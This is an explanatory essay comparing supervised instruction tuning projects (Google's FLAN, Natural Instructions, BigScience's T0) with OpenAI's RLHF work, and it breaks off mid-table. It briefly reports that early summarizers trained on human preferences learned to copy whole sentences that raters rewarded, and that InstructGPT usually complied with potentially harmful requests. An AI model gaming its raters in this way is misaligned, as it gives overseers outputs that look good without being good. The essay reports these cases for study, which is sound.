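# Instruction tuning outside AI safety teams, 2021–2022, and what it shows about the need for RLHF

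## What is instruction tuning, and why does it matter for judging safety research?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests written in ordinary language. Developers take a model that has learned only to predict text and train it further on many tasks, each stated as an instruction and paired with a suitable response, with the aim that it will also follow instructions that were not in its training. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google, the Allen Institute for AI, several universities and BigScience, an open research collaboration, built such models using only supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. At about the same time, OpenAI's alignment team, whose job was to get AI systems to act as people intend, built instruction-following models by also using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of the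 model's outputs guide its training. This work led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

### The problem after GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, was a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Until then, good results on a task had usually required fine-tuning a model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that a large enough model could often perform a task from a description in its prompt. Zero-shot use gives the model the instruction alone. Few-shot use adds some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. Neither changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot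 and 71.2% few-shot.

Worked examples help because a base model continues patterns, and an instruction alone doesn't show which pattern to continue. Suppose the prompt is "Write a polite two-line note asking my neighbour to turn the music down." On the web, a sentence like that might well appear in a list of writing exercises, so a base model could plausibly continue with "Write a polite note asking your landlord to repair the heating. Write a letter of complaint to a hotel." An instruction-tuned model would write the note: "Hi Sam, your music has been coming through the wall late at night. Could you turn it down after ten?"

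Real cases look much the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, about a child, a young man and another child. The researchers chose that prompt by hand to illustrate the failing, so it doesn't show how common the failing was. Another of their examples gives a better idea of frequency. When asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, GPT-3 gave an answer about half the time, so it had the ability but users could not rely on it to answer.

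Few-shot prompting was an awkward, partial remedy. Someone had to write the examples, and it is not obvious what they should be for an open-ended request. When Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair baseline for their own models, two of them each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before users' requests.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with the problem by changing the model's parameters. The developer collects pairs of an instruction and a target response. The response can be a demonstration, which a person writes to show the model what a good answer looks like, or it can come from an existing research dataset. The model receives the instruction and the first part of the target, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the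 probability of the token that actually comes next in the target. It repeats this for every token of every target.

The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the target tokens given the instruction. In the notation of *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), with an instruction *I* and a completion of *n* tokens *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I, C_1, \ldots, C_{j-1})$$

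Suppose the target for the neighbour prompt begins with "Hi", and the base model gives that token a probability of 0.02 because another writing exercise is a more likely continuation. The token then adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. The total loss includes the response's tokens but not the instruction's, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter points out that the loss is otherwise the same one developers use to train base models. Instruction tuning applies this procedure to many tasks at once, in the hope that the model learns to do what the text asks in general. Google's FLAN was an early test of this.

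Instruction tuning used familiar methods in 2021 and took little computation by the standards of the field. Ouyang and colleagues reported that supervised tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a little over 0.1 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Strong base models and good training pairs were scarcer, which affected how easily other laboratories could have done the same.

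### What a preference adds

RLHF, in the form OpenAI used for InstructGPT, has three steps. First, contractors write demonstrations and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them, as above; Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the tuned model generates several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors rank them, and the developer trains a reward model on the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Its loss for a pair in which the rater preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂ is −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Finally, the tuned model generates responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the tuned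 model's parameters towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model.

The rankings in the middle step are preference data, and they hold information that demonstrations lack. A demonstration gives one acceptable response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the implied target as probability 1 for the token the demonstrator used and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. A harmless synonym and a falsehood both get 0. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, named this as one cause of the gap between imitating human text and producing good text. They added that training a model to imitate also pushes it to copy the poor examples in its data. A preference ranks one whole response above another, so it shows the model what to avoid as well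 as what to aim at. It also applies to text the model itself wrote, including mistakes no demonstrator would make.

People can also judge things they cannot do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human comparisons between short video clips, without any demonstration of a backflip. For text, this means a model can in principle write better than the people who wrote its training examples. Stiennon and colleagues found this with summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries, but with length held constant, raters still preferred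 a larger feedback model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

The extra information comes from the raters, not the reinforcement learning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe that passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information. They prove that, under idealized conditions, using a reward model produces the same final model as fitting the preferences directly. In practice, using a reward model tends to work better. The explanation they find best supported is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a good judge is easier to learn from the same data. Preferences can also mislead. In OpenAI's first application of the method to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ended up with summarizers that mostly copied whole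 sentences from the article. Raters liked the results, possibly because checking for copied text was a quick way to check accuracy.

### Why the comparison bears on safety research

RLHF for language models came largely from people who were worried about the safety of more powerful systems. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a step towards communicating people's actual objectives to machines, citing concern about misalignment between the two. Ziegler and colleagues called learning rewards from language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by longer-term worries about misaligned AI. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its programming interface (API), and its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company had applied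 its alignment research to its product.

The qualifier "largely" is needed because Christiano and colleagues themselves cite a long line of earlier work on reinforcement learning from human ratings, much of it in robotics. Ziegler and colleagues also mention a separate group that was learning rewards for summarization from human evaluations at the same time.

Whether this safety research brought chat assistants forward, and by how much, is a question about its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented dates, that RLHF helped release a usable assistant to the public in November 2022, and that supervised tuning would have produced a comparable one by May 2023. The impact on the date is then six months, however central RLHF was to the released product. If supervised tuning had instead produced a worse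 assistant by November 2022, the impact would be a difference in quality.

Safety researchers have disagreed about whether a six-month shift would be good or bad. Earlier assistants might count as a benefit because they gave researchers realistic systems to study, or as a harm because they drew money and competition into AI sooner. The size of the shift matters on either view. If other groups were already reaching the same result through supervised training, RLHF deserves less credit or blame. This argument holds only if those groups were reasonably independent of the safety researchers and their models were heading toward the same result, not just something with the same name.

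### Following instructions, being chat-ready, being released

"The same result" can mean several things here, and people arguing about RLHF often confuse them. A model follows an instruction if it does the task when given a single request. It is chat-ready if it can answer open-ended requests from ordinary users over several turns, reliably enough for a company to release it as a product. The company's decision to release it also depends on the interface, the cost of running the model, the safeguards around it and how much embarrassment the company will risk.

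InstructGPT shows that a model can follow instructions well without being ready for chat. It followed instructions far better than GPT-3 did. But when Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions and usually complied with requests that could lead to harm. Customers mainly used it for tasks other than conversation, and chat made up 8.4% of the API prompts in the dataset that the researchers sorted by use.

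OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its API in January 2021, 22 months before it released ChatGPT. According to Ouyang and colleagues, instruction tuning for those early versions used only demonstrations. The gap shows that a company could offer customers a supervised instruction-following model and still be a long way from a mass-market chat product. It doesn't show how long OpenAI held back a finished assistant, because the company improved both its base models and its tuning in between.

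The supervised projects of 2021 and 2022 are therefore direct evidence about instruction following, which their builders trained for and measured. They are only indirect evidence about readiness for chat. A model that can classify a film review on request, or answer a question about a paragraph, has part of what an assistant needs, and how large a part depends on how much more conversational training it would have needed. The projects are even less direct evidence about release, because a research group can publish a capable model without planning to run a public service.

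## How did Google's FLAN teach a model to follow new instructions?

In September 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google Research described FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They wanted a model that could do an unfamiliar kind of task from the instruction alone. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing research datasets rewritten as instructions, a method called multitask instruction tuning. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning, and they commissioned no new demonstrations.

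GPT-3's developers got their results by phrasing each task like text that might have appeared in the model's training data. To test whether one sentence implied another, they ended the prompt with "true, false, or neither? answer:" and had the model predict the next word. FLAN asked "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", which is much closer to how you would ask a person.

### The base model

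FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, the base model behind Google's dialogue system LaMDA. LaMDA-PT's training text was unusually rich in conversation, with 1.12 billion dialogues alongside 2.97 billion documents (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). FLAN's developers used the model as it was before Google tuned it for conversation.

Despite all the dialogue in its training data, LaMDA-PT did not answer requests. When the researchers gave it the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most tasks that called for generated text when given FLAN's plain instructions. To make the baseline fair, Wei and colleagues instead gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that GPT-3's developers had designed. Their published comparisons therefore understate the difference between LaMDA-PT and FLAN that a user typing ordinary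 requests would have noticed.

### Turning datasets into instructions

Writing a large instruction dataset from scratch would have been expensive, so the team reused 62 public datasets, each a collection of inputs with correct outputs, and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. Summarization was the largest cluster, with 11 datasets, and translation had eight. Seven datasets covered natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another. Other clusters covered reading comprehension, sentiment, paraphrase, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, turning structured data into sentences, and "closed-book" questions, which the model has to answer from memory. The datasets closest to chat were two conversational question-answering datasets in a miscellaneous cluster.

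For each dataset the researchers then wrote ten prompt templates by hand, or 620 in all. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with an inference example about the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov, who spent a record 438 days in space in 1994 and 1995. The dataset pairs a sentence giving those facts (the premise) with a second sentence, "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space" (the hypothesis). Two of the templates turn the pair into these instructions:

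- The premise comes first, followed by "Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that" and the hypothesis.
- The prompt opens with "Read the following and determine if the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise", and then gives the two sentences under the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis".

The target response is "yes" in both cases. Each time an example came up in training, the program picked one of the dataset's ten templates at random.

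Up to three templates per dataset inverted the task. With a dataset of film reviews, the model would normally read a review and classify it as positive or negative. In an inverted template, it was given the classification and had to write the review. The researchers included these templates to add variety, but the templates also gave the model some practice at writing passages instead of one-word answers.

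FLAN's developers also added the list of permitted answers to the end of each classification prompt, so the model could produce one of them directly. The usual way to get a classification from a language model was to compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", and take the higher. That can go wrong when the model divides its probability among "yes", "correct" and "that's right", because "no" can then score higher than "yes" even though the affirmative answers are more probable in total.

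### Balancing large and small datasets

Some of the translation datasets had more than ten million examples, while CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, had 250. Sampling in proportion to size would have trained the model almost entirely on translation.

Wei and colleagues used two limits. They kept at most 30,000 training examples from any dataset, and they gave a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. If dataset *i* has *n*ᵢ examples, its share of the training samples is

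$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\ 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\ 3000)}$$

In a mixture of three datasets with 500, 3,000 and 30,000 examples, the 3,000 limit sets the weights at 500, 3,000 and 3,000, so the datasets supply about 8, 46 and 46 percent of the samples. Without the limit, the shares would be about 1, 9 and 90 percent. The largest dataset still contributes more variety than the middle one because its samples come from ten times as many examples, each repeated less often.

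The exact limit probably mattered little. *OPT-IML* (2022), a later instruction-tuning project at Meta, tested limits from 128 to 16,384 on a 30-billion-parameter model. On average, the model did better with any of these limits than with none, but results barely varied below 4,096, and a limit of 128 did almost as well as the best one.

### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of task

A model can appear to follow new instructions when it has only practised something similar. For example, training on one question-answering dataset will help with another. Some earlier work counted a task as new if its dataset was absent from training. FLAN's developers counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no datasets from the same cluster of similar tasks.

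Google's researchers tuned a separate model for each cluster of tasks they tested, starting from LaMDA-PT each time. To test natural language inference, they tuned the model on the other clusters but left out the paraphrase datasets as well as the seven inference datasets, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also imply each other. The published scores for "FLAN" therefore come from several models trained the same way, each tested on a kind of task left out of its tuning.

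Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between clusters are partly a matter of judgement. Sentiment analysis, for instance, could count as a small part of reading comprehension. Every cluster also consisted of well-known research tasks that a short instruction could describe, which limited how unfamiliar a held-out task could be. The test shows that FLAN generalized from some of these tasks to others.

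The pretraining text might also have contained the test questions. To check, the team removed test examples that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text and scored the model again. Four datasets had almost no clean examples left. Two of these were inference tests built from Wikipedia, and nearly all their overlap was in the source passages rather than the hypotheses the model had to judge, so the researchers thought it unlikely to have helped. Among the remaining datasets, the model's score fell by more than 1 percent on only two.

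### Results

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The paper first reported 19 wins over zero-shot GPT-3, but Wei and colleagues later found that they had scored TriviaQA on different questions from those GPT-3's developers used, and correcting this added a win.

These counts use whichever template did best on a separate development set. The average over all the templates better reflects what someone would get from an ordinary instruction, and by that measure FLAN wins on 19 datasets instead of 20. The table gives averaged scores for eight of the datasets, as percentages of correct answers.

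| Dataset and task | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 3: does one text imply another? | 39.3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| OpenbookQA: multiple-choice science | 41.8 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| ARC Challenge: harder school science | 42.0 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | 3.2 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 |
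| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 21.9 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 66.5 |
| StoryCloze: choose a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag: choose a paragraph's continuation | 57.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 56.4 |
| ReCoRD: fill in a missing name | 87.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 67.8 |

GPT-3 and FLAN had different base models, so comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, gives better evidence of what the tuning did. Bosma and Wei (2021) reported in *Introducing FLAN* that tuning improved on zero-shot prompting for all but four of the 25 datasets.

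Some of this gain came from making existing abilities easier to use. On the full TriviaQA development set, LaMDA-PT scored 18.4% zero-shot and 55.1% with ten worked examples in the prompt, while FLAN scored 55.0% without examples. In French-to-English translation, too, FLAN without examples did about as well as LaMDA-PT with them. In both cases the base model already had the knowledge, and tuning removed the need for examples. On OpenbookQA, however, LaMDA-PT reached only 50.6% even with examples, compared with FLAN's 77.4%. Part of that larger gain may be due to the list of options, which presented the alternatives together.

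Natural language inference was among FLAN's clearest successes. Zero-shot GPT-3 scored about 35% on the three rounds of ANLI, an inference test designed to be hard for models, compared with 33% for guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that inference problems rarely occur in natural text, so they are awkward to phrase as text for a model to continue. Phrasing them as questions avoids this difficulty if the model has learned to answer questions.

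Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven datasets that test common sense or working out what pronouns refer to. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a paragraph, which a base model already learns to produce. FLAN scored slightly lower than LaMDA-PT on HellaSwag and 20 points lower on ReCoRD. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning is not useful where the instruction is largely redundant.

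FLAN had two weaknesses that would matter in a product. Its accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt. On RTE, another inference dataset, accuracy averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points across templates that worded the same task differently. On CommitmentBank the standard deviation was 14.7 points, though the test set had only 56 examples. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut that to 4.4 points and raised average accuracy from 64.1% to 82.6%, so few-shot prompting still helped after tuning. On most datasets, FLAN also did worse than smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for the task, but it performed reasonably well on many tasks without a training set for each.

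### What produced the gain

Wei and colleagues ran three main ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to measure its effect. In the first, they held out three task clusters (inference, closed-book questions and common sense) and tuned models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters, adding the largest first. With summarization alone, the average score on the held-out clusters was 49.9. Adding translation raised it to 55.0, and adding reading comprehension raised it to 59.3. Adding sentiment analysis did not help. With all seven clusters the average was 63.5 and still rising, which suggested that more kinds of task would raise it further.

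The number of datasets also rose from 11 to 39 over the same series, so this experiment can't separate the effect of task variety from that of data quantity. A supplementary test kept all seven clusters and compared using one dataset per cluster with using up to four. Using more datasets improved performance by almost 10 percent on average. The researchers also tried one, four and ten templates per dataset, which made little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. They had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to particular phrasings, and they called the result striking. Much of the manual work in the recipe may therefore have been unnecessary.

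The second ablation varied model size, using versions with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on held-out tasks. It made the three smaller models worse on held-out tasks, even though they improved on the tasks they had trained on. The researchers tentatively suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation, and because they tried no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, their results don't show at what size in that range tuning starts to help.

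In the third ablation, the team tested whether the model improved because of the instructions themselves or simply because it had practised many tasks, however they were presented. They tuned one model on only inputs and outputs. In a translation example, it would see an English sentence and have to produce the French one, with nothing to indicate that translation was wanted. They tuned another model with the name of the task and dataset in front of each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

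FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out task clusters. When tested with natural instructions, the model tuned without any instructions averaged 37.3, and the model tuned on dataset names averaged 46.6. The latter averaged 47.0 when tested with dataset names. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough to reach FLAN's level, and dataset names were only a partial substitute for written instructions. The model tuned on dataset names did beat FLAN on natural language inference, by 60.2 to 56.2, but Wei and colleagues attributed this largely to one high score on CommitmentBank's 56 test examples.

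This last experiment is the best evidence that FLAN learned something about instructions themselves. It is also evidence that supervised learning was enough to teach this, since all the models compared had the same kind of training and differed only in the text of their prompts.

### Open-ended requests

The benchmarks are weak evidence of how FLAN would have handled the requests people later brought to ChatGPT. Most of the benchmark questions have a correct answer, often a single word. For translation and for turning data into text, the team scored outputs by their overlap with a reference text. The team trained FLAN on summarization but did not test it on that, because most of the articles were longer than its 1,024-token input limit. The team also did not ask people to rate open-ended responses.

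Wei and colleagues published selected examples of FLAN's output, and some are close to what an assistant should do. When asked what to do on a sunny weekend in Copenhagen, FLAN suggested the Tivoli Gardens and a canal tour. It also rewrote a remark about laundry in a passable Shakespearean style, and on request it changed sentences from present to past tense or from active to passive. None of these useful abilities corresponds exactly to a dataset in the training mixture.

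The longer pieces were less convincing. For "Write a sad story about carrots", the researchers generated sixteen outputs of at least 150 tokens and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. It opens well, with carrots arriving at market still wet with dew. A man buys one for his sick mother, but by the end he plans to buy every carrot in the market so that none will be left when she dies. Another prompt supplied a plot in which John moves to Mountain View, spends an evening in San Francisco, gets a COVID vaccine and votes in an election. In FLAN's version, John never moves, and he is a candidate rather than a voter, confident of winning because his opponent is unvaccinated. The researchers labelled that output "cherrypicked", so a typical one was presumably worse.

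FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. When asked for the second word of "Conan went to the store to buy some pencils", it answered "pencils", "Conan", "store" and "buy" in different attempts. When asked to give Barack Obama's profession in Danish, it translated the question into Danish, though it could answer the same question in Chinese. The Danish error resembles the base model's behaviour, since FLAN treated the request as text to work on.

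These weaknesses are unsurprising given the training data. Many targets were short labels or brief factual answers, and training cut off targets at 256 tokens. Apart from summaries, translations and the inverted templates, the model had little practice at writing a paragraph, and almost none at giving advice, explaining or conversing. Wei and colleagues noted that they had used short instructions, typically one sentence, for well-known tasks, and that other tasks might need longer instructions with explanations. Selected examples can't show how often FLAN would have satisfied an ordinary user. OpenAI later addressed that question directly by tuning GPT-3 on FLAN's data and asking raters to compare the resulting model with InstructGPT.

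### What it cost

FLAN was tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. The pretraining corpus of its base model, LaMDA-PT, contained 2.49 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as many. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference if pretraining didn't cover the whole corpus. Wei and colleagues report that tuning took less than 2 percent as many steps as pretraining, which implies at least 1.5 million pretraining steps. At the 256,000 tokens per step that Thoppilan and colleagues report, the base model must have processed at least 384 billion tokens. Even by that lower figure, tuning added less than 0.07 percent more tokens.

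Tuning also took little hardware time compared with pretraining. It ran for around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 processors, or 3,840 chip-hours at two cores per chip. Pretraining the base model used 1,024 chips for 57.7 days, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, so one tuning run used about 0.3 percent as much. The evaluation needed a separate run for each held-out cluster, but ten runs would still come to less than 3 percent.

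The other ingredients were also inexpensive. The datasets were public, the training objective was the standard one, and Google released the code that converted the datasets into instructions. By October 2021, a laboratory that already had a base model of similar size could have used FLAN's method to make it follow short, well-defined instructions. This would have taken a few days of computing, plus staff time to adapt the code and check the results, but no contractors to write or rank responses and no reward model.

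Bosma and Wei said that others had trained models on instructions before and that their own contribution was to do it at scale. Their result at 8 billion parameters looked discouraging for groups that could not afford a model with tens of billions. Within weeks, however, the BigScience collaboration reported that T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, did improve on unseen tasks.

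## What did academic and open projects build?

Other groups also trained models this way, at least one of them before Google. Between April 2021 and April 2022, academic and volunteer collaborations published three large collections of written instructions and tuned models on each, again using only supervised learning. Their models were much smaller than FLAN, and their instructions were longer and more varied.

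### Natural Instructions

Researchers who build language datasets often hire crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for pay, and give them written instructions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (April 2021, five months before FLAN), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues at Arizona State University, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington proposed training models on these instructions. They pointed out that people can do an unfamiliar task after reading such instructions and a few examples. They thought one-line prompts were too simple for many real tasks.

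The group asked the creators of nine datasets, most of them about question answering, for their instruction sheets and raw data. A sheet usually described a series of steps. The one for QASC, a set of science questions, had seven. The researchers split the sheets into the smallest steps that made sense on their own, so QASC became separate tasks such as writing a fact, combining two facts, writing a question and writing a wrong answer. This produced 61 tasks with 193,000 instances, each an input paired with its output. The researchers capped each task at 6,500 instances.

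The original sheets differed in layout and style, so the researchers rewrote them all to fit one schema:

- a title, and a one-sentence prompt that leads into the input
- a definition, which gives the detailed instructions and is usually the longest part
- things to avoid, and points that need emphasis or caution
- positive examples, each an input with a correct output
- negative examples, each an input with an unacceptable output
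- reasons why each example is good or bad, and suggestions for repairing the bad ones

One task, for instance, asks for questions that test whether a reader understands how long events last. The definition describes the kind of question wanted. The things to avoid might include questions whose answers the passage states outright, and a negative example would then be one such question, with the reason it fails.

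This work took between 5 and 34 hours per task. The resulting tasks were clear, at least to people. Participants who had not worked on the dataset correctly answered more than 96% of 240 instances from 12 of the tasks.

Mishra and colleagues also stated formally what it means to learn from instructions. Let task *t* have an instruction *I*ₜ and a set *D*ₜ of input-output pairs (*x*, *y*). In ordinary supervised learning, the developer trains a model *M* on some pairs from *D*ₜ and tests it on others from the same set:

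$$M(x) = y \quad \text{for } (x, y) \in D_t$$

The model sees new instances of a task it has practised. It needs no instruction, because the training pairs have already shown it what to do. In the second setting, the developer trains on one set of tasks and tests on another:

$$M(I_t, x) = y \quad \text{for } (x, y) \in D_t,\ t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{eval}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_{\text{eval}}$ contains only tasks that were absent from training, so the model has to work out what to do from the instruction. This tests whether it can generalize to a new task, such as labelling a film review for the first time after reading a definition of the job. If it had been trained on thousands of labelled reviews, labelling another would only require generalizing to a new instance. Models need to generalize to new tasks to handle requests that users write themselves.

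The group tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order. BART scored 13 when it was trained and tested without instructions, and 32 when it was trained and tested with them. The "19 percent" gain associated with the project is this 19-point increase, which more than doubled the score.

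Tuning had taught BART, a tiny model, what form an answer should take, but it was still poor at the tasks. In the first version of the paper, which divided the tasks differently, instructions raised BART's score from 17 to 28, while copies of BART trained directly on each test task averaged 63. The researchers also read 30 outputs on each of three tasks and compared BART's mistakes with those of GPT-3, which they had prompted but not tuned. GPT-3 added redundant text to between 87% and 100% of its answers, and BART never did. But 45% of the science questions BART wrote were vague or invalid, compared with 30% of GPT-3's.

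Negative examples did not help GPT-3. In a separate test on three tasks, adding positive examples to a short prompt raised its score from 13 to 21, while adding negative ones lowered it to 11. Mishra and colleagues suggest that copying a pattern is easier than working out what is wrong with one. These examples were only added to the prompt, whereas preference data is used to train the model.

### T0 and its pool of prompts

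The BigScience collaboration published T0 in October 2021, a few weeks after Google's FLAN, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021). BigScience used largely the same method as Google's team and differed mainly in how it got the templates.

The organizers of the Public Pool of Prompts (P3) built a web tool for writing prompt templates and invited the research community to contribute. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries did so. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand the prompt. The organizers encouraged variety because they wanted the model to cope with different wordings and nobody knew what made a prompt work. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user introduces themselves as a Quora administrator, describes two posts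 and asks whether they can merge them. The finished collection held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

The base model was T5, which Google had already publicly released. The largest version has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth of FLAN's 137 billion. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the output. GPT-3 and FLAN are decoder-only models, which process the prompt and the answer as a single left-to-right stream. Unlike them, T5 was pretrained to fill in short gaps in text, so the researchers started from a version that had been further trained on next-token prediction for another 100 billion tokens.

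The researchers trained T0 on 39 datasets and held out four kinds of task: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. They could therefore test a single model on all four, whereas Google had tuned a separate model for each cluster of tasks it tested.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. If anything, the comparison favored GPT-3, because T0's score on each dataset was the median over all available prompts, while GPT-3's came from a single prompt that Webson and colleagues believed its developers had chosen by testing prompts on validation data. T0 did better than FLAN on two of the datasets used to compare them, about the same on two and worse on two.

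T0 lost to GPT-3 only on Winogrande, a pronoun test, and HellaSwag, where FLAN had also struggled. When the researchers cut the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts, leaving only the paragraph to complete, T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. This supports the Google team's view that instructions add nothing to a task that is already text completion. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande.

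#### Does training on more prompts make a model less fussy?

Users can't be expected to know which wording works best with a model, so the BigScience researchers measured how much T0's accuracy depended on wording. For each test dataset, they recorded the median score across prompts and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores), which is smaller when wording matters less.

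In one experiment they kept the training datasets fixed and varied the number of prompts for each:

- With one prompt per dataset, accuracy on held-out tasks was already well above that of the untuned T5, but the spread did not consistently shrink.
- With an average of 5.7 prompts, the median rose on 8 of the 11 test datasets and the spread narrowed on 7.
- With an average of 8.0, after adding prompts that changed the task (for example, by supplying an answer and asking for the question), the median rose on 9 and the spread narrowed on 8.

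Another experiment used every available prompt and increased the number of training datasets. Going from 39 to 49 raised the median score on all five held-out datasets but narrowed the spread on only one. Going from 49 to 55 raised all five medians and narrowed the spread on two. More datasets made the model better on average, but the steadier results came from using more prompts per dataset.

They also ran ten of their prompts for RTE, an inference dataset, through GPT-3. One of the ten, which GPT-3's developers had already published, scored 58.8%. The other nine had a median of 53.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Their interquartile range was only 1.3 points, but that consistency is worth little because GPT-3 did poorly with nearly every wording.

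#### What T0 was not

One training run of T0 took 27 hours on 512 TPUv3 cores, only about 2.6 percent of the processor time that had gone into pretraining T5. Webson and colleagues expected that dozens of organizations could repeat the work, and they released the models, the prompts and the tool.

T0 was also far from an assistant. When the researchers asked T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism, it answered "yes" to both. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often it went wrong. But its training consisted largely of choosing among short answers, which gave it little practice at explaining why a belief is false or questioning a premise.

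### Can small models learn to follow instructions?

Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but BigScience found that it improved T5 even at 3 billion. If FLAN's result held generally, most universities could not usefully take part in this research, because they did not have very large models.

Webson and colleagues offered two explanations but tested neither. One was the base model, since earlier work had repeatedly found that pretraining on gap-filling works better than next-token prediction for models that will later be fine-tuned. The other was the prompts, which they considered more varied in length and style than FLAN's. That variety might also explain why adding templates helped T0 but did almost nothing for FLAN.

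Six months later, another BigScience group tested the first one. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained models of several designs on the same 168 billion tokens, then tuned each on T0's data. They tested the models on T0's held-out tasks with T0's prompts, and on a broader set whose prompts copy the ones GPT-3's developers wrote for an untuned model. The table gives average accuracy. Guessing would score 41.7 on T0's tests and about 33 on the others.

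| Architecture | Pretraining task | T0's tests, before tuning | T0's tests, after tuning | GPT-3-style tests, before tuning | GPT-3-style tests, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Predicting the next token | 42.4 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| Decoder-only | Filling gaps | not tested | 50.3 | not tested | 47.1 |
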